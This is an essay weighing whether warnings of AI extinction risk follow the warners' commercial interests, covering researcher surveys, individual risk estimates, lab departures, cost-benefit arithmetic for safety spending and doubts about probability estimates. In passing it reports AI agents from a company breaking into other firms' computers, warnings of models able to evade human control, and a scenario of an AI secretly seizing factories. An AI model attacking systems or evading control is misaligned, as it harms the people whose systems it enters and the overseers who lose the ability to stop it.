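In autumn 2026 several critics argued that the harm people most neglect is military. A writer in The Nation says that "the killer robots are already here" and that they kill because they follow human orders. He cites the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Another system, Where's Daddy?, tracked those people so that the army could bomb them once they entered their families' homes. According to Arab News, such tools reportedly raised the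 number of targets Israeli analysts identified from about 50 a year to as many as 100 a day. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Robert Sparrow, likewise complains that the debate over future doom obscures the people AI weapons are killing now.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, discusses an incident that is hard to dismiss as a lesser danger. CNN had reported that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, but the model's output had misled them. Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction, and he is angry that it got so little attention in a month when so many people were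 discussing rogue machines.

The discussion does neglect military AI, but it's much less clear that talk of extinction caused this. Armed forces keep their work secret, and governments rarely want to limit their own weapons. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it exempted systems built only for military use. Kayser-Bril found no mention of societal collapse in the Commission's policy document from that year, so fear of superintelligence is an unlikely reason for the exemption. Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* also blames people who talk about AI ethics for ignoring war, which suggests that the neglect has causes common to them and people who warn of extinction.

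*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a more direct link. It accuses AI companies and safety organisations of using a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify replacing established safety methods with vague new ones. It argues that armed forces adopt AI faster and with lower standards as a result. This would be worse than distraction, because the language of safety would be making weapons less safe. But the arms race could have most of this effect without the existential risks, since a general who fears that China will automate its forces first doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to accept a less reliable system.

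Fear might also help governments agree on rules for weapons, if it leads them to take the dangers of military AI seriously. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* treats autonomous systems in military decision-making as one of the gravest risks the United States and China share.

Biddle's best point is more about the remedy than about how much attention present harms receive. Someone who has heard only about machines escaping control may conclude that people are safe as long as a human stays in charge. But humans were in charge when the analyst asked about the Chinese ship and the officers prepared to intercept it, so human control is not enough to keep people safe.

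## Do views of the danger follow people's interests?

People's views of the danger follow their commercial interests only loosely. Many researchers with no AI product to sell are worried, while most heads of the largest technology companies have said that they aren't. If the warnings were mainly a way to make money, the people who stood to gain from them should warn more than everyone else. People inside the laboratories do tend to expect more dramatic progress than academics do, which fits the accusation. But people choose their employers partly because of what they already believe, so the job may not have produced the opinion.

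### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

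AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In the 2023 survey, the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

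Scott Alexander relies on this survey for the first argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, and says that independent experts are just as concerned as those at big companies. He is right that laboratory staff can't account for the result. The sample probably contains too few of them, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to survey. But an average for the whole sample can't support his comparison, because it doesn't show whether company researchers worry more than academics.

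The people who answered had mixed interests. Strict regulation could hinder their work, but 72% wanted more research on AI safety, which would bring some of them money. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. So if they were exaggerating the danger to influence policy, they weren't all seeking the same policy.

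In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania stresses that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or lower and a quarter at 25% or higher, which he takes to mean that the field can't agree on anything. This spread also makes it hard to explain the opinions by people's interests, since people with similar jobs hold very different views.

The survey's main weakness is that nine out of ten people didn't reply, and those who were worried may have been more willing to answer. This kind of self-selection can make a large difference. The audience at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk* gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the discussion began. But they had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, whereas AI Impacts presents its survey as being about progress in AI.

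Self-selection could have inflated the level of concern in the AI Impacts survey. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were one and a half times as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 41% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely to reply, with about 20% of them answering compared with about 7% of the rest, their true share would be 26%, so a quarter of the field would still be seriously worried.

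Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues looked for nonresponse bias in the 2023 survey and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring but incomplete, because nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think about extinction. The wording of the questions seems to matter less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey used four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes, and three produced a median of 5% and the other 10%.

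Many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but it isn't usually their main worry. In the 2024 survey, 83% said they were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46% said the same about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

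AI experts are also much more hopeful than the public. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. If the experts' careers bias them at all, it seems to be towards optimism. They may also be more hopeful because they know more about what the technology can do.

### Inside and outside the laboratories

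For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies, four who had left them, and nine academics. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI able to improve itself would lead to explosive growth. Critics of the industry would predict this difference, because the companies hope to sell investors on explosive growth.

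The gap has other explanations. Laboratory staff can see models that outsiders can't, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion has good reason to work where it might happen. A professor who talks about an intelligence explosion may also lose more respect among colleagues than a laboratory researcher would. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, notes that the "AI winters" left the field wary of predictions.

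Despite the academics' doubts about explosive growth, at least four of the nine identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Across the whole group, 20 of the 25 did, so even if the other five were all academics, four academics must have been among the 20. The sample is small, though. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of those came through professional contacts or the recommendations of earlier participants. Krueger also has an interest, since he runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

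Well-known individuals' estimates don't follow their financial interests either. The estimates are from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), except Geoffrey Irving's, which is from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Person | Position | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | University researcher in AI safety | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of a nonprofit that wants a halt | over 95% |
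| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI to found a nonprofit | 46% |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | University researcher | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | Formerly at Meta, now runs an AI company | under 0.01% |

The two company heads who warn estimate the risk at about the same level as Hinton and Bengio, and much lower than Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky. That doesn't fit the idea that people exaggerate in proportion to what they have to sell, though it fits the suspicion about nonprofits somewhat better. But a laboratory employee can be just as alarmed. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and the companies don't agree to slow down.

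The list is rough evidence because some of these people meant extinction and others meant any permanent disaster, they had different periods in mind, and people who collect such numbers tend to pick striking ones. Views varied similarly in a less famous group, the 50 Nordic researchers and experts whom the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked about the risk before 2050. Some thought the evidence for it very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to guess. The highest estimates, 60–80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*), and mathematics professors don't usually profit from the sale of language models.

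### What the founders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is that the heads of AI companies were worried before they had anything to sell. His best example is Amodei, who met Yudkowsky and others on 27 October 2013 to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The record of their debate is 62 pages long. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he spoke on the 80,000 Hours podcast about his fear of a careless race.

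Amodei can't have invented a fear in 2013 to sell models that Anthropic released a decade later. Altman's February 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence is slightly weaker evidence that the fear came before the stake in an AI lab, because he was planning OpenAI with Musk three months later.

Despite the early statements, the founders' agreement is not good evidence of danger, because their beliefs probably explain why they founded these companies. Suppose that in 2013 one computer scientist in a hundred thought superintelligence was possible soon and very dangerous, and that these people were 50 times as likely as their colleagues to start a laboratory to build it. About a third of the founders would then hold this view, even if nobody had lied or discovered anything new. Founders who have built careers on the belief may also find it hard to give up.

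A better test of motive is whether the founders' warnings grew stronger as their companies grew. For several years they softened instead. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay he left out extinction and named disruption to jobs as the only specific drawback. That October, Amodei published a long essay on the benefits of AI, partly because people regarded him as a "doomer". Both men seem to have had more reason to sound reassuring as their companies succeeded.

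The founders' warnings grew stronger again in 2026. Critics link this to the sale of shares, but by then the founders had also seen their own agents break into other companies' computers. Either the sale or the break-ins could explain the change in tone.

Alexander's third argument is that the supposed corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb". This adds little, since companies sometimes adopt foolish plans. Statements people make after leaving the companies are more useful.

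### People who left

Several of the best-known people to leave AI laboratories did not become calmer about the danger, which would be surprising if they had exaggerated it because of their pay. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, as saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. It also reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies.

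Some people gave up or risked money, which is good evidence that they mean what they say. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before its shares began trading, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Kokotajlo's case is clearer because he knew how much he might lose by staying free to criticise OpenAI, whereas Alexander only infers how much Coxon gave up.

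Coxon also said that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear privately. A company that invented the danger to impress investors would sound more frightened in public than in private. His account is hearsay, but he had no obvious reason to flatter executives whom he was accusing of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he was less impressed by how well OpenAI's staff understood the stakes.

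The people who left aren't a representative sample of their colleagues. Someone who thinks the danger is small has no reason to resign over it, and if she changes jobs, it doesn't make the news. Even if dozens of worried people have left, as Alexander says, thousands have stayed. Those who leave may also gain attention or donations for a new organisation. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, still doubts the danger. According to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she told reporters that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could disprove.

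Hinton and Bengio have the best credentials among the people who warn from outside the companies. Alexander says neither belonged to a major AI company, which is a little misleading about Hinton, who spent years at Google. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Neither needed the warnings to become famous, because their reputations rest on work they did before they joined the campaign.

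In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger are sincere but argues that working in the industry makes people worse forecasters. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents, which was already widely known. Ball thought this showed no inside knowledge. He found Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% equally unconvincing because Hubinger didn't explain how he arrived at it.

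Ball makes the same complaint about hopeful forecasts, such as Demis Hassabis's prediction that AI could eliminate all disease in about ten years. People who work on a technology every day may overrate its power, which would inflate both their fears and their hopes. This might explain why laboratory staff expect faster growth than academics do, and why, as Portfolio reports, the typical expert on a separate forecasting panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do.

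However, researchers outside the laboratories have been moving towards the insiders' view. In 2016 the respondents to AI Impacts' survey thought there was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Their estimate was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. We can't yet check these forecasts, and the industry's enthusiasm may have influenced some of the respondents. But the most natural explanation is that the technology improved faster than academics had expected. Ball's explanation also can't easily account for the many academics who put the risk at 10% or more.

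### The people who play the danger down

Late in 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Only Musk had said outright that AI was an existential risk. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an all-powerful AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared how AI works to how a microwave oven works. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but avoided the question of extinction.

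The companies weren't unanimous. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Sundar Pichai of Google acknowledged that humanity might lose control of the technology. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that anyone who sells AI profits from predicting doom. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so Nadella would have gained if fear made OpenAI more valuable, yet he chose to reassure people.

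A critic might reply that these executives have different interests. Microsoft and Amazon already have huge revenues and want to avoid new rules, while a young laboratory needs investors to believe that it will transform the world. This would explain why some executives sound alarmed and others don't, but it also implies that other young AI companies should sound alarmed. LeCun's company doesn't fit, because investors value it highly even though he isn't alarmed.

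There is some direct evidence of motive among the doubters. In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a meeting in 2014 at which Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg, who brought LeCun and other Facebook researchers to help, didn't want legislators to think that companies like his would harm the world by moving into AI. He may have believed that Musk was wrong, but he was also protecting his company from regulation. Views within Meta differ today. According to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and warned that society might not be ready for the speed of progress.

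In his 2021 survey of the objections, Yampolskiy argued that AI researchers and technology executives have an obvious conflict of interest when they dismiss the danger. Their salaries, shares and future opportunities depend on developing AI freely, and they may fear that a small concession will lead to a moratorium. He compared them to tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. He also mentioned senior researchers who had contacted the people behind a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they worried about the paper's effect on research funding.

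Some of the doubters' interests are not financial. Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, on how superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth. Someone who takes pride in her intelligence may not want to believe that a machine will surpass it. That could make her reject good evidence, although it could equally lead her to dwell on the possibility.

Baum distinguishes between politicised scepticism, which has some purpose other than understanding, and intellectual scepticism, which aims for the truth. Zuckerberg's appeal to Musk was politicised, whatever Zuckerberg believed. Khlaaf's demand for testable claims is intellectual. So is an objection from Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology. He told Scripps News that designing a deadly virus isn't enough, because assembling it requires the right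 steps in the right order and conditions, and one mistake can ruin it. Biologists can check that claim regardless of who pays him.

Yampolskiy applies his standard unevenly. He says most AI researchers aren't experts in AI safety, so their doubts shouldn't count for much. But people often become safety researchers because they are worried, so a poll of only safety researchers would find plenty of worry whether or not the danger was real. And if general AI researchers lack the expertise for their doubts to count for much, Alexander can't cite their fears as expert opinion.

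LeCun deserves the same defence as Amodei, because he dismissed the danger long before he had his own company. His defence is weaker, since he already worked for Facebook when he helped Zuckerberg argue with Musk, while Amodei had no job in technology in 2013. But doubt about the danger also predates today's companies. In 2009 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control.

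## Why act on a warning from someone who gains by it?

A warning can deserve action even when the person giving it profits, because the right response depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what people could do about it. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her beams are rotten and offers to replace them for $20,000. She suspects he just wants the work, so she puts the chance that he is right at 5%. A collapse would cost her $100,000, so her expected loss is 5% of that, or $5,000. That is too little to justify the repair, but enough to justify paying an independent surveyor $300 to look at the beams.

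The 5% already reflects her distrust, so if she also ignored the warning because he wanted the job, she would be counting his motive twice.

### The steps

The same reasoning applies to a public danger:

1. Estimate the probability of the harm over some period.
2. Estimate its size and multiply the two to get the expected harm.
3. Estimate what share of the risk a particular measure would remove.
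4. Compare the harm this avoids with what the measure costs.

The warner's motive matters only if someone relies on his word for one of these quantities, such as the probability or how well his remedy works.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes a risk's seriousness by its scope (how many people it threatens), its severity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. The American judge Richard Posner, in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), also considers the cost of protection. He imagines a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Sirens, emergency broadcasts and lessons about the warning signs would be worth the money. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth.

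### What a small cut in the risk is worth

US agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure of $14.2 million, which is the total many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of any particular person. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

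There are about 340 million Americans. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, would save 34,000 of them on average, which is worth about $483 billion.

Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove 1% of whatever risk there is. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the programme lowers it by 0.01 percentage points and produces that $483 billion benefit. It breaks even if the chance of extinction is about 0.021%, or 1 in 4,800.

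| Chance of extinction | Value of removing 1% of the risk | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $483 billion | $48 |
| 0.1% | $48 billion | $4.80 |
| 0.021% | $10 billion | $1 |
| 0.01% | $4.8 billion | $0.48 |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% and then decides that the people warning her exaggerate tenfold would lower her estimate to 0.1%. She should still support the programme, because at that risk it returns almost five times its cost. Her distrust would have to cut her original estimate nearly fiftyfold to change the answer. Even if she were 95% sure that the warners had made the whole thing up, and thought the risk was 1% if they hadn't, her estimate would be 0.05%, and the programme would return more than twice its cost.

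A reassuring analysis can be mistaken too. Bostrom points out that when experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that their calculation is seriously flawed may be much larger than that probability.

The example's weak point is its assumption that $10 billion would remove 1% of the risk. If it removed only 0.1%, the break-even probability would rise tenfold to 0.21%, and the programme would no longer be worth its cost at an estimated probability of 0.1%.

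Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) divides what society spends each year on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a critical review of the book, explains the calculation for asteroids. About $4 million a year went on assessing and avoiding the threat, and Posner put the cost of a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion. That spending would have been about right if such a strike happened about once in 800 million years, but the estimated frequency was about once in 250,000 years.

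The same test applies to AI. The eleven main funders of AI safety expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. At the official value of a life, the death of every American would be a loss of $4.8 quadrillion, so that spending would be about right if the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 2.7 million. Companies and governments also spend on safety, but even if the true total were ten times as large, the implied chance would be only 1 in 270,000.

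Parson warns that this is a very rough guide, because it doesn't account for whether more money would help. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible it is. He also notes that the book quickly set aside superintelligent machines, on the grounds that they would take decades of scientific advance.

### Do future generations have to count?

Bostrom's own argument relies heavily on the value of lives that haven't begun yet. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on it. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. He concludes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should give priority to avoiding existential catastrophe, though he calls this a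 rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

Many people don't accept that failing to create future lives is a loss on this scale. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, also object that a government that followed the argument would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and would soon lose voters' support. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead and give future generations no weight.

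Shulman and Thornley give the example of a ten-year package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of 9 billion, that would save 181,500 Americans on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range at the time, for a total benefit of $1.27 trillion. If they suppose that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

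Under these cautious assumptions, the $10 billion AI programme would break even at a probability of about 0.15% instead of 0.021%. Its benefits would easily exceed its cost at 1%, but would fall slightly short if distrust had cut the estimate to 0.1%. With the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, break-even falls to about 0.06%, so the programme would be worth its cost even at 0.1%. Cutting the estimate tenfold for distrust therefore usually leaves the programme worthwhile, but the result can depend on the other assumptions.

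The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like this one and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this "a low bar", but they don't show that the package would meet it. They also have ties to the field. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and they rely on an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher and prominent effective altruist, who puts the danger from AI at 10% over a century.

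### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has no obvious stake in AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. He then models an average person who decides how much to give up each year for ten years, before a single moment of danger that everyone either survives or doesn't. His main assumptions are:

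- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, and falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. For example, optimal spending is zero if the risk is only 0.1% and the other baseline assumptions hold.

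The 15.8% looks too high even on these assumptions. Average consumption is $56,000, so a typical American would give up about $8,800 a year, or $88,000 over the decade. In return, her risk of dying would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equations in the March 2025 version seem to include ten years of spending in the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If so, counting all ten years of cost would make spending nothing the best response to a 1% risk, and spending would become worthwhile at a risk of around 2%.

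That differs from the $10 billion example because Jones assumes that safety is far more expensive. At his baseline rate, $10 billion would remove about 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%. Neither number comes from data. Shulman and Thornley expect early spending to achieve much more than later spending because the best projects are still unfunded. If so, a modest programme would be worthwhile even if an enormous one wasn't. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

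Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also get a large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid even a risk of around 1%. But their figure assumes that the spending would eliminate the risk completely, and nobody knows how to do that.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what it would gain by harming or helping them. Such models can show how much to spend if the danger has a given probability, but someone has to estimate that probability first.

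### A probability from somebody else

The argument works best when the probability comes from a source other than people who sell AI. If their word were the only evidence for a 1% risk, these calculations would just base a budget on their sales talk.

Suppose a vaccine maker that stands to gain warns the government about pandemics. The government doesn't have to trust the company, because the company's motive doesn't affect how much reducing the risk is worth. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, which suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering that yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

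The US Army Corps of Engineers builds flood defences, so it also stood to gain from warning about floods. It estimated that New Orleans had a 0.33% chance of flooding each year, which *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) converts to almost 10% over thirty years. The city flooded in 2005. One flood can't prove the estimate right, but anyone who suspected the Corps of exaggerating could have checked the estimate against the record of past storms.

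Superintelligence has no such record, so the nearest substitute is the opinion of researchers, most of whom have no AI product to sell. Even with a large allowance for worried researchers being more likely to reply, AI Impacts' latest survey suggests that about 26% of researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If everyone else thought the chance was zero, the average would still be about 2.6%, far above the level at which the $10 billion programme breaks even. This argument assumes that researchers' guesses are at least somewhat informative as probabilities, but it doesn't depend on believing any chief executive.

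### Accepting the danger without the remedy

A government can accept the vaccine maker's warning without buying its vaccine. Shulman and Thornley list other ways to prepare for a pandemic, including better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a network that checks waste water for unfamiliar germs. The company's vaccine may still be the best choice, but the company is a poor judge of that, so the government should compare the options itself.

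People who warn about AI propose very different remedies, such as research grants, outside testing, licences, limits on open models and a complete halt. Even if the danger is real, each remedy needs its own estimate of how much risk it would remove and what drawbacks it would have. Someone who gains from a warning can mislead people more easily about the remedy than about the danger, because outsiders may know even less about whether a safety technique works than about whether the problem exists.

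Some of the drawbacks are also hard to express in money. Parson agrees that society should do more about bioterrorism, but says that Posner's arithmetic can't show what to do, because the main remedies are wider police powers and limits on scientific freedom. A law that stops anyone from publishing a powerful open model raises the same problem, because it reduces freedom and gives more power to the companies that keep their models private.

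A useful check is to ask who would receive money or power if people adopted the remedy. Posner's book repeats a claim that climate scientists exaggerate global warming to win research funding. Parson calls this nonsense, because the measures climate activists want would fund clean energy and might leave less money for climate science. A scientist who only wanted grants would do better to say the danger was still uncertain and needed more study.

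AI-safety groups do better on this check when they call for a halt than when they ask for more safety research, since they would do much of that research themselves. Anthropic does better when it proposes a waiting period for new models than when it proposes a power to block releases.

Expected-harm reasoning doesn't automatically favour slowing down. In slides from November 2025, Jones asks what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. People who value it a great deal would accept a 33% risk, while those who soon have enough would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, for instance by curing cancer and heart disease, even the second group would accept a risk of about 25%.

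That result depends on counting death in a human extinction as no worse for each person than death from cancer. Anyone who agrees with Bostrom that extinction also destroys the future would accept much less risk. The result is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building, so its executives' promises of cures deserve the same scrutiny as their warnings.

In his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner writes that the necessary measures "cannot be left to scientists" and that law and the social sciences have a crucial role. With AI, the scientists often work for the companies that the measures would regulate, a further reason to have other people choose the measures. A legislator who takes Amodei's warning seriously but distrusts his company could vote for mandatory outside testing and still refuse to let Anthropic pick the testers.

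## What if the probability of extinction cannot be estimated?

If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, governments can justify cheap precautions by expected harm, but not very expensive ones. A $10 billion safety programme may be worthwhile whether the risk is 3% or 0.3%. A long halt to AI development might be worthwhile at 3% but a mistake at 0.3%, so the case for a halt depends on an estimate that critics say nobody can make.

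### Where the numbers come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) look for a way to justify an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. A forecaster could count similar past events, reason from a trusted theory or point to a record of accurate forecasts. They conclude that none of these works for AI.

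Car insurers estimate risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should occur, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

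A good record at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who overestimate rare dangers. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts under one scoring rule and a trillion under another, so they call this kind of bias undetectable.

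That goes too far, because their calculation spreads the questions over every level of probability. Someone who suspects a forecaster of inflating rare risks can ask her only about rare events. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If her estimates were right, there was only a 5% chance of that result. The test could expose a habit of inflating rare risks, but passing it wouldn't show that she is right about extinction.

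In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament in late 2022, careful people gave very different estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3%, with a quarter of the experts at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38%. The participants argued for months, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor think the figures mostly measure how much different groups worry.

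Their best argument is that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government makes a company stop publishing its models, it owes the company a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, makes the related argument that analysts should examine how a disaster would actually happen. Its two authors usually write about environmental issues and claim no expertise in AI. They criticise a 2025 RAND study that tried to rule out ways for AI to kill everyone. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, but thought an AI might secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas. They ask why an AI that could take over factories to make gas couldn't also make warheads. This is a fair criticism, but it's hardly a reason to think extinction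 less likely, since it suggests that nuclear war could kill everyone after all.

Doubts about an estimate don't automatically make the danger smaller. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only if its main argument is correct. The full calculation is:

total risk = (risk if the argument is right × chance that it is right) + (risk if it is wrong × chance that it is wrong)

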